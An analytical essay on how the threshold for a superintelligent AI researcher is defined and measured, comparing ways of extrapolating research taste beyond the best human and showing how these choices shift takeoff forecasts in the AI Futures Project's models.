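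Measuring taste is hard, partly because researchers disagree about what good taste would choose. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judge research proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers compared the same proposals separately, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which they reported strong confidence. If there is a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time.

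The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart because the same model wrote them all, and safety research gives less clear feedback than work on training efficiency. Still, the result casts doubt on ranking researchers by asking their colleagues. If experienced people can't agree on which of two proposals is better, they may not agree on who is best at choosing proposals. A panel could also mistake a researcher who shares its opinions for one with excellent taste.

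Judging proposals by their results would avoid this. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, tests whether a model can predict which approaches will yield insights before anyone has tried them. It uses how quickly a paper gains citations as a stand-in for the quality of the idea. Citations are easy to count, but famous authors and large labs attract more of them, so accumulated advantage distorts this measure too. *TastyBench* also notes that there has been little earlier work on how much improved taste would speed up AI research, the number both definitions depend on.

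An AI company could estimate *R* for taste more directly. Before running a set of experiments, it could ask all its researchers which ones they would choose, then run them all and compare how much progress each person's choices would have produced. Everyone would have the same compute and options, and a few hundred experiments would average out most of the luck. This would take a lot of compute, because the company would have to run many experiments that its best researchers had advised against. Small experiments would need less, but the people who choose those well may not be the best at choosing large ones.

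## Extending the human scale past the best human

Estimates of the gap between the best researcher and the median are based on people, but no person has reached the threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), so a forecaster has to extend the human scale upwards. *Pseudocode for the model*, a draft description of an early takeoff model that appears to be Eli Lifland's, ends with rough notes on how to measure AI performance. One option is to track AI as it crosses the human range. The author thought this was okay, except that it is "unclear what happens after you're better than the best human".

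### Three curves through two points

The December 2025 model sets research taste at 1 for the median researcher and at 3.7 for the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.09 standard deviations (SD) above the median. The threshold is three times as far above the median, at 9.27 SD. The research taste at that level depends on the curve the forecaster draws through the two points.

On a normal curve, each standard deviation adds the same amount. Taste rises by 2.7 between the median and the top researcher, so it rises by three times that, or 8.1, between the median and the threshold. Taste at the threshold is therefore 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 times the median.

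On a lognormal curve, each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. Every 3.09 SD multiplies it by 3.7, so three such steps above the median give 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median.

A Pareto curve is a power law, in which the share of people above a level *x* falls as a fixed power of *x*. For the upper half of the researchers, the formula is

share above *x* = 0.5 × *x*^(−*a*).

This formula gives one half at *x* = 1, as it should for the median. The share has to be 0.001 at *x* = 3.7, so 3.7^*a* = 500 and *a* is about 4.75. The share above the threshold is about 9.2 × 10⁻²¹, so *x*^4.75 = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ and *x* is about 14,000.

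| Distance above the median | People above this level | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 SD | 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.33 SD | 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3.09 SD | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4.75 SD | 1 in a million | 5.2 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 6.00 SD | 1 in a billion | 6.2 | 13 | 68 |
| 9.27 SD | 1 in 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 9.1 | 51 | 14,000 |

Of the three curves, the Pareto curve is the lowest below the top researcher and the highest above. The curves differ by a factor of only 1.5 at the 90th percentile, but by more than 1,500 at the threshold.

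The survey of twelve people is a weak test of which curve is right. It can be used to compare how steeply taste rises near the top with how steeply it rises across the whole upper half. The ratio of the two would be 1 for a lognormal curve, about 0.89 for the normal curve described above and about 1.12 for the Pareto curve. Lifland's ratios of 1.01 and 0.95 fit the lognormal best, but the second, which assumes a smaller company, is about halfway to the normal curve's ratio.

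The calculation also works backwards. Suppose an AI has 51 times the median researcher's taste. On the lognormal curve it is at 9.27 SD, just reaching the threshold for a SIAR. On the Pareto curve, since 51 is about 3.7³ and 3.7^4.75 is about 500, the share of people above it is 0.5 / 500³, or one in 250 million. The inverse normal curve converts that rank to 5.8 SD, well short of the threshold. On the normal curve the AI is at about 57 SD, roughly six times the threshold.

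The Pareto result makes some sense, even though it sounds extremely strict. If taste followed that curve and everyone alive had gone through the process that produces the company's researchers, about 30 people would be as good as this AI. It would be odd to call it superintelligent if a few dozen humans could match it. On the other two curves, nobody would come close to matching the AI.

### Kwa's doubt and the limits on taste

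The December model uses the lognormal curve. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, questioned this in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Kwa, who had written a summary of the model, said he had no idea whether someone 9 standard deviations above the human median could find research ideas 50 times better.

Lifland replied that Kwa's summary had left out the model's limits on taste. These limits make taste grow more slowly than an exponential in practice, though he considers an exponential generally a good approximation around the human range. He cited the survey of twelve as evidence that it fits within that range.

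The reply answers only part of Kwa's question. The limits keep the model's estimate below the full 50-fold improvement, but they don't show that the right figure is 40 rather than 5. The survey covers researchers only up to the best one, and Kwa asked about a level three times as far from the median. The model's other main assumption about taste, that AIs move up by a fixed number of SD for each doubling of effective compute, also comes from the human range. The AI Futures Project estimated that number from how quickly past AIs crossed the human range on various metrics.

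An invented formula shows how little the human range can reveal about a limit. Suppose that

1 / taste = 1 / (taste without a limit) + 1 / limit.

| Limit (times the median) | Top researcher | AI at 9.27 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 3.69 | 48 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 34 |

A limit of 100 reduces the AI's taste by a third but the top researcher's by less than 4%. No survey of a dozen people could detect a difference that small, so an exponential can be a very good approximation for humans even if it is a poor one for a SIAR.

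In this example, the limit also means that the AI meets the December definition of a SIAR but not the April one. It is still at 9.27 SD, which is enough for the December definition, but it reaches only 34 times the median, and the April threshold is 3.57³, or about 45 times the median.

The AI Futures Project says that the limits of intelligence usually slow the takeoff to artificial superintelligence (ASI) only somewhat. This can only be true if the limits are usually well above the ASI threshold. The model's forecast therefore depends on how far intelligence can exceed the best human's, which is the question Kwa raised.

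Despite his doubt about taste, Kwa's median forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. He expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. His model replaces the December model's 33 parameters with 8 and does not include research taste as a separate skill. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and he ignores the later kind. He intends the model to predict when AI will match human researchers, not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. He writes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

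Another participant in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discussion objected to treating taste as a general ability at all. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and researchers can only learn them from experiments, including ones they read about. The rules become less useful as the field moves on to larger models and unfamiliar methods. Thinking longer also helps researchers choose experiments, but the commenter suspects the benefit falls off sharply.

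If that is right, an AI that reaches 9 SD can't stay there without a steady supply of new results, so the company's compute limits the AI's taste as well as the number of experiments the company can run. Unlike a person, an AI can study every experiment the company has ever run. That might raise it far above the best human without it learning any better from each result, but it would probably still run short of new results eventually.

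### What a better researcher has to choose from

The early model in *Pseudocode for the model* gives another way to think about limits. It has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own expected efficiency gain and times for design, programming, running and analysis. A research team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the one with the best expected gain for the time it takes. Taste here is the number of experiments a team compares, whereas the 3.7 in the December model is a ratio of value. The pool can be used to calculate how many experiments a team would have to compare to reach a given ratio.

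Suppose the value of experiments is lognormal with an SD of one doubling, and the median researcher picks at random. The top researcher's choices are 3.7 times as valuable, which is 1.9 doublings, so she has to pick the best of about 20. To make choices 51 times as valuable, an AI would have to pick the best of about 75 million. The pool has only 10,000 experiments, so even an AI with perfect judgment would typically pick one about 14 times as valuable as a random one.

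If the SD is three doublings, the top researcher only has to pick the best of two or three experiments, and an AI reaches 51 by picking the best of about 20. Choosing perfectly from the same pool would typically give about 3,000 times the value of a random pick.

Two labs whose best researchers are equally far ahead of the median can differ greatly in how much room is left to improve on those researchers. The best researcher is already finding most of the good experiments if most experiments are about equally useful, but is missing nearly all of the best ones if a few are thousands of times as useful as the rest. A company could use its past experiments to help tell which situation it is in, although it would know little about the experiments nobody ran.

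A real lab's pool of experiments isn't fixed. As the lab uses up its best experiments, choosing perfectly among the rest becomes less useful. A better researcher also thinks of experiments that nobody else would have put in the pool, and most of the room for improvement may be there. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Lifland coded a model with a pool of experiments in early 2024. They see some promise in the approach but didn't find time to explore it in detail.

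### The case for headroom

In the April forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they believe that AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans through experiment selection alone. Much of the forecast depends on this, because they expect hardware shortages and delays to cause sharply diminishing returns unless selection improves.

The best researcher's taste is an estimated 3.25 times the median's. A factor of 1,000 equals nearly six gaps of that size multiplied together, far more than the two a SIAR needs. On the Pareto curve, though, the December threshold is about 3,900 times the best researcher's level, so room for a 1,000-fold improvement wouldn't be enough.

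The forecasters first observe that human research taste shows no sign of a ceiling. It appears to be heavy-tailed, and they don't see sharply diminishing returns among the best researchers. If the task itself stopped anyone from doing much better than today's best, several top researchers should be bunched together just below the maximum. The lack of such a cluster is decent evidence against a ceiling right at the top of the human range. But a ceiling at ten or thirty times the best researcher would hardly change the human distribution, so the lack of a cluster is no evidence against one there. The tail may also look heavier than it is if colleagues mistake luck and extra compute for taste.

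Another argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb usually justified by assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a thing's lifetime. If every moment is equally likely, there is a 1 in 2 chance that at least as much time remains as has already passed, a 1 in 3 chance that at least twice as much remains, and so on. For research taste, the argument treats the gap between the median and the best researcher as the part already seen. This gives a 1 in 3 chance of at least two more gaps of that size above the best researcher, and about a 15% chance of the nearly six gaps in a 1,000-fold improvement.

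Even those figures are generous, because today's best researcher was not placed at random between the median and the ceiling. A more modest claim still holds, and it is the only one Kokotajlo and Lifland make with any confidence. The ceiling is probably not exactly at the last point anyone has measured, because that would be a coincidence, though it would not be one for a task with a maximum score, such as addition.

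The three curves also give different answers to their speculation that a thousand or a million Earths might produce someone with ten times the taste of today's best. With one company of a thousand researchers on each Earth, the best person on any of them typically beats our best by roughly these factors:

| Number of Earths | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
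| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 18 |

Only the Pareto curve allows a factor of ten, and reaching it would take about 56,000 Earths. The thought experiment helps people see what a curve implies, but it isn't separate evidence that ability can extend past the best human, since anyone who doubts the curve will also doubt that the other Earths would have such people.

For the last step, beyond the best human, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that all possible humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds. AI developers can vary the brain's size, its architecture and the way it learns, and the human brain has known inefficiencies. This is their best argument because it doesn't depend on how ability is distributed among humans. Evolution had to build a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, but there is no reason the best mind for choosing machine-learning experiments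 should meet those constraints.

A larger space of possible minds doesn't by itself create more room to improve at a task. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses without ever losing, and no possible mind can do better. If the outcome of an experiment depends on details that nobody can know without running it, even a much better mind will have to run it. The argument makes it likely that some possible minds have better research taste than any human, but it doesn't establish how much better, so "1,000 times better" is a guess.

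Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea until he can no longer stand, and then wonders how deep the water gets miles from shore. They also say they put little effort into estimating where the progress multiplier levels off, because the story in *AI 2027* would be basically the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

### Persuasion and forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI has little room to surpass trained people at many real-world cognitive tasks, because chance makes some error unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. They accept that AI has left humans far behind at chess, but expect few such tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or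 at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Later evidence on persuasion challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The canvassers therefore can't have been near the limit of what persuasion can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Donating isn't clearly such an act, because donors may be glad to have given the money.

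The result also doesn't show that AI beats the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median. Suppose the median canvasser raises $100 a day and the AI raises $300. On a logarithmic scale, the AI meets that condition only if the best canvasser raises no more than about $144, since 1.44³ is about 3. If the best canvasser raises $200, the AI would have to raise $800. An AI's results can therefore refute the claim that people are near the limit even if the AI is far from superintelligent at the task.

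Forecasting is harder to judge because the scale can determine who seems to be right. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of occurring, given all the available information. Someone who always says 80% will average 0.16, and nobody can reliably do better. A median forecaster whose probabilities are off by 20 percentage points averages 0.20, and the best forecaster, off by 10 points, averages 0.17.

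If the gap is a plain difference in scores, an AI has to average 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11 to qualify, which no AI can do because 0.16 is unavoidable. If the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale of the forecaster's error from the correct 80%, the best person's error is half the median's, and an AI has to halve it twice more, to 2.5 points. An AI can do that, and it would average just over 0.16.

Both sides could cite the same AI as evidence. Its score would beat the best human's by less than 0.01, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say isn't meaningful, but its accuracy would also be two gaps above the best human's. A tournament would need about 300 independent questions of this kind just to show reliably that the AI was better than the best person, and few national elections are held each year.

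The unavoidable error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an AI reads every local newspaper, finds enough evidence to predict outcomes correctly nine times in ten, and gives each prediction a probability of 90%. Its error would average 0.09, and it would pass even on the plain difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit applies to people with a certain amount of information, and part of an AI's advantage may come from having more.

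### Chess

Machines are clearly far better than people at chess. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, would never match the top chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Chess also has a widely used scale of ability, so it is a good test case for the twice-the-gap condition.

The Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If player A is rated *D* points above player B, A's expected score per game is

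1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the Elo scale is logarithmic in the odds.

The best human is rated about 2,850, and the strongest programs, called engines, are rated about 3,650. With an 800-point gap, the best human would score about one point in every hundred games against an engine. The median player's rating depends on who counts as a player. The medians in the table are rough, and the first is little more than a guess.

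| Pool of players | Median | Threshold | Engine's lead over the best human, in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who knows the rules | 800 | 6,950 | 0.4 |
| Rated tournament players | 1,700 | 5,150 | 0.7 |
| Grandmasters | 2,500 | 3,550 | 2.3 |
| The world's top 100 | 2,660 | 3,230 | 4.2 |

Engines pass if the pool is grandmasters and fail badly if it is all tournament players. The condition requires a lead of at least twice the gap between the best human and the median player, so with an engine lead of 800 points, the median has to be at least 2,450, a rating very few tournament players ever reach. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the 800 could easily be wrong by a couple of hundred points. An error that large could change the result for grandmasters, but not for either of the broader pools.

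If the gap is measured from ordinary tournament players, the chess engine, the standard example of superhuman ability, is less than one gap above the best human, because Carlsen is further ahead of a typical tournament player than the engine is ahead of him. Anyone who regards engines as vastly better than people at chess must either measure the gap from a very selective pool of players or accept that two gaps is a much stricter standard than "vastly better".

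The higher thresholds may be impossible for any player to reach. Against an engine rated 5,150, the best human would draw about one game in 280,000 and lose the rest. But even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. If today's engines drew 90% of their games against a perfect player and lost the others, the perfect player's rating would be only about 35 points higher than theirs. That rating would be well above the best human's but too low to meet the twice-the-gap condition.

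The company researchers who set the standard for a SIAR are more like grandmasters than like chess players in general. The trained SAT taker who sets the median for ASI is probably much closer to an ordinary tournament player. An AI as far ahead of the best researcher as chess engines are ahead of Carlsen might therefore qualify as a SIAR but fall well short of the ASI standard for the same work.

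The December procedure gives yet another answer if a forecaster follows it literally. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that no amount of study would let Carlsen match an engine, and the same is true of every possible human, the engine is at the 100th percentile and passes whatever the pool. A forecaster who instead assumes that ratings keep following a bell curve above the best human gets a finite rank, and the engine fails when the pool is tournament players. The two results differ only because they rest on different assumptions about hypothetical people.

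Chess engines could also play millions of games against themselves and find out at once who won, an advantage that research AIs may lack. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discussion, one commenter could imagine endless training of this kind for chess or for algorithms that factorise matrices, but struggled to think of a similar task where going far beyond human ability would make AI development take off. AI research does provide feedback, since a company can measure whether a change made training more efficient. But each result can take days and a great deal of compute, so even if AIs can surpass the best researcher by as much as engines surpassed the best chess player, they might take far longer to do it.

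## How the definition changes the forecast date

To forecast when AI will reach a threshold, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach it without AI help, and then how much sooner they would reach it with that help. The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) affects both estimates, because the gap between the median and the best researcher determines how far the AI has to improve and how much research speeds up along the way.

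### Human-only years

In the April forecast, total research stands at 10 years when AI matches the company's median researcher and at 15 when it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and it grows by half again with each further gap. With a gap multiple of *k*,

human-only years from SAR to SIAR = 15 × 1.5^*k* − 15.

The forecasters' multiple of 2 gives about 19 years. It would be 7.5 years with a multiple of 1 and about 36 with a multiple of 3. Each further gap takes longer than the last because it adds half of a larger total.

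In the formula, each doubling of total research brings a fixed number of doublings, *r*, in the value of the AI's labour. Going from 10 years of research to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose this brings roughly a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, which makes *r* about 4. They accept that *r* should fall as AI improves but treat it as constant over short periods. If *r* falls quickly, the two gaps above the best human will take more research than the formula predicts.

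Tom Davidson, who models takeoff with equations from economics, estimated in 2022 that *r* was 2 and later revised it to 1.2. He mainly measures how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to new abilities that older algorithms might not reach with any amount of compute, and those are much harder to measure.

The 10-year and 5-year figures are both guesses. The forecasters call the first a quick estimate and give the second an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. If crossing the gap takes 1 year, the total grows by 10% per gap, and going from a SAR to a SIAR takes 2.3 human-only years. If it takes 25 years, the total multiplies by 3.5 per gap, and going from a SAR to a SIAR takes nearly 400 human-only years. The forecasters' simulation gives an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Uncertainty about how long one gap takes therefore affects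 the forecast far more than whether the definition requires one gap or three.

### From research years to months

The second step uses progress multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that they can divide the years humans alone would need by these numbers because each multiplier compares the pace of research with and without AI at the same stage, when the remaining ideas are equally hard to find.

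For the superhuman coder (SC), the forecasters multiply guesses about five effects, such as wasting less compute and putting all the company's chips behind one project at a time, and lower the product from 5.8 to 5. The same method gives 417 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which they reject as too high. They use 25 instead because two survey-based estimates are 26 and 24. The agreement surprised them, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor is the square root of the survey's 6.25, so an error in the survey would move both.

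The multiplier for a SIAR follows from its definition. Two gaps in research taste, each a factor of 3.25, raise the SAR's multiplier of 25 to 264, which the forecasters round to 250. For ASI, they start from 1.25 further steps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR, which would multiply progress by about 18. They cut this to 8 because they expect diminishing returns.

In the simulation the multiplier grows steadily from one milestone's value to the next, by the same percentage for each equal share of the research. If *Y* is the number of human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*,

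calendar years = *Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

At a constant 25 times the human pace, 19 years of research would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take less than one month. If the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the research, the formula gives three and a half months, which matches the forecasters' median of 0.3 years. The table applies the same formula to other gap multiples, without rounding the multiplier.

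| Gap multiple | Human-only years from SAR | Multiplier at the threshold | Calendar months from SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 81 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 19 | 264 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 858 | 4.7 |

Raising the multiple from 1 to 3 requires almost five times as much research but only a little over twice as much time. In this forecast, defining superintelligence as three gaps instead of two would delay the date by about five weeks.

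### A wider human spread

A larger ratio *R* between the best and the median researcher raises the threshold, which is *R*² times the best researcher's level. It also raises the multiplier at the threshold by the same factor. The net effect on the forecast date depends on what else changes with *R*.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the 5 years between the median researcher and the SAR separately from the survey ratio of 3.25. A different ratio would have changed only the multiplier and left the human-only years at 19. In their calculation, therefore, a wider spread brings superintelligence sooner, even though the AI has to be much better to qualify.

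That is hard to justify, because if the best researcher is ten times as good as the median instead of three times, AI presumably needs more research to get from the median level to the best. The last column of the table allows for this by fixing *r* at 2.9, the value at which a gap of 3.25 takes 50% more research.

| *R* | Threshold (times the best) | Months from SAR, 19 human-only years | Months from SAR, *r* fixed at 2.9 |
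|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 3.25 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

With *r* fixed, a higher threshold gives a later forecast date, but the wait grows proportionally less than the required improvement in the AI. Raising the ratio from 2 to 10 makes the threshold 25 times as high and the wait two and a half times as long.

### The dates, and a second set of forecasters

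The April forecast starts from an SC in March 2027 and gives a median date of July 2027 for a SAR, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. The median lengths of the three steps from SC to SAR, SIAR and ASI are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about nine months in total. The median date for ASI is later than that sum implies, thirteen months after the SC, because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes.

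Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR. The 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6, since 380 human-only years take about 5.9 calendar years at these multipliers and the forecast's interval for the SIAR ends in 2034. The range for the step from SIAR to ASI is much wider, from 0.01 years to more than 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress slowing dramatically before ASI if the company gets no more chips.

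Professional forecasters at FutureSearch also answered questions about the steps up to the SIAR, four for the first step and three for the second.

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar years | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only years | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar years | 0.3 (0.04 to 5.6) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) |

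FutureSearch expects the step to a SIAR to need less human research than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, but to take about three times as long. Dividing its median for human research (11.5) by its median for the time taken (1) gives an average multiplier of only about 12, less than half of what the April forecast assigns to a SAR at the start of the step. The medians of three people's answers needn't be consistent, but the disagreement seems to be about how much AI speeds up research rather than how far away the threshold is. FutureSearch is also much more confident that the step won't take decades of human research.

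### The December model: taste and effective compute

The December model simulates the loop between effective compute and research taste rather than estimating human-only years. In this loop, AIs gain a fixed number of standard deviations of taste for each tenfold increase in effective compute. As METR points out, the model can forecast takeoff because it has a second phase, in which superhuman taste speeds up research more than automated coding can.

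The forecast estimates how fast AIs will gain standard deviations in research taste from how fast past AIs moved through the human range on other metrics, but taste may improve faster or slower than the skills those metrics measure. Lifland said on AXRP that how quickly AIs improve at taste is the most important parameter for a very fast takeoff, and that essentially nobody has studied it in public. He suggested testing how well AIs predict the outcomes of experiments.

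Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly the research needed for further progress grows. In the median case, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or about 1.8, while a tenfold increase in software efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^0.315, or about 2.1. The research requirement grows faster, so improvements in taste alone can't sustain the loop's pace.

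Dividing 0.248 by 0.315 gives 0.79, which corresponds to *r* in the April forecast. To double the AIs' productivity, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the AIs work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long. With *r* at 0.79, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The AI Futures Project calculates that the April forecast in effect used an *r* of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. At those values, each doubling takes 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the one before.

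The value of *r* also determines how much the gap multiple matters. Suppose a SAR starts with 15 years of accumulated research and a multiplier of 25, the ratio *R* is 3.25, compute doesn't grow, and the multiplier rises with total research at a constant *r*. Unlike the April simulation, this example doesn't include a separate guess about the multiplier's final value.

| *r* | Months to one gap above the best | Two gaps | Three gaps | Any number of gaps |
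|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (close to the April forecast) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | at most 4 |
| 1.2 (Davidson's later estimate) | 6.4 | 12 | 16 | at most 36 |
| 0.79 (the December median) | 13 | 30 | 54 | no limit |

The definition of superintelligence affects the forecast date much more if takeoff is slow. When *r* is 2.8, progress accelerates so sharply that the AI passes every threshold within four months, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. When *r* is 0.79, a third gap adds two years. Nothing can improve without limit, so the first two rows can't hold forever, but they may hold for long enough for the AI to pass the second or third gap.

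The December model's takeoffs are usually faster than in the last row because the company's compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. The uncertainty about *r* is also large. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone makes each doubling take less time than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the April forecast. Among runs that reach an SC in 2027, 35% accelerate that strongly, partly because settings that make coding improve quickly also tend to speed up the takeoff.

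### One year and three years

With Lifland's settings, the December model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of an automated coder (AC) and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, which he thinks would often bring ASI within three years even when better taste alone doesn't cause an explosion. He also expects companies with plenty of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

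Most of his adjustment concerns takeoffs that last between one and three years. The probability he gives to a takeoff that short rises from 17% to 30%, while the probability he gives to one lasting less than a year rises by only four percentage points. The threshold matters a good deal in a one-to-three-year takeoff because the AI may take many months to get from the level of the top experts to what counts as ASI.

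On AXRP, Lifland gives a median of about two years from AC to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. But his median dates for the two are four years apart, at 2032 and 2036. Similarly, his median dates for AC and an intermediate milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), are three years apart, while his median for the time between them is only 1.25 years. Readers who subtract one median date from another will think he expects a slower takeoff than he does.

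Kokotajlo's views on takeoff are close to Lifland's, but he trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when full coding automation will arrive. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more, for now, than evidence about particular parameters.

### The ratio and the taste slope

In the December model, a larger ratio between the top and median human researchers always brings the SIAR sooner. The top researcher is at 3.1 SD and the SIAR threshold is at 9.3 SD, so the AI has to gain 6.2 SD whatever the ratio is. With a larger ratio, each SD the AI gains speeds up research more.

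If the other median settings stay the same, each doubling takes about 33% longer than the last at a ratio of 3.25, 20% longer at the model's 3.7, and 15% longer at the 4 that Lifland adopted in a later update. At about 5.3 the doublings stop slowing down, and at 6.25 each takes 6% less time than the last. Whether better taste alone produces an explosion therefore depends on which of the April survey's two answers is used, 3.25 for taste or 6.25 for research as a whole. To qualify, an AI has to be about 39 times as good as the best researcher at 6.25, compared with 11 times at 3.25, but it would probably reach the higher threshold sooner.

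The taste slope is the number of SDs gained per tenfold increase in effective compute. It has a stronger effect because a steeper slope both lowers the effective compute the AI needs to reach the threshold and makes research speed up more as effective compute grows. The median figures imply a slope of about 1.35 SD, so the 6.2 SD from SAR to SIAR take about 4.6 tenfold increases. If the slope were 1.7 SD or more, improvements in taste alone would keep the doublings from slowing down.

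### How many SDs ten times the compute buys

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's quality by 1.2 SD. He describes the figure as a bit above 1, with huge error bars. The same increase also provides three times as many copies of the AI and 1.25 times the speed, so an AI company that put everything into quality would presumably gain more than 1.2 SD.

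The closest evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Greenblatt converts both models' percentiles among human test-takers into SDs and finds that GPT-4 scored higher by 1.2 SD on the LSAT law school test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SD, or 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. The figure is similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3, and he thinks each step used about ten times the effective compute in reinforcement learning.

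Other comparisons give much higher estimates. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 SD for less than three times the compute, which would make the slope about 4. But progress in the middle of a run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt notes that Go programs as a whole crossed the human range more slowly. He also uses brain size as a comparison. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12%, score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is 20 SD of brain size, which would predict a gain of 6 SD on the same trend. Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight, and it extrapolates a modest correlation beyond the range of human brain sizes.

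The table shows what each slope would mean in the December model, with its other median settings unchanged.

| SD per tenfold effective compute | Basis | Tenfold increases from SAR to SIAR | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exams and reasoning models | 6.2 | 1.64 |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's overall estimate | 5.2 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | Implied by the December medians | 4.6 | 1.21 |
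| 4 | One AlphaGo Zero run | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Brain size and IQ | 1.0 | 0.61 |

The units only roughly match, because people who take the SAT differ from one another far more than researchers at a leading AI company do. An improvement of 1 SD among test-takers might therefore equal 2 SDs among the researchers. The exam results would then support a slope much steeper than 1, but only if research taste improves as fast as exam scores do.

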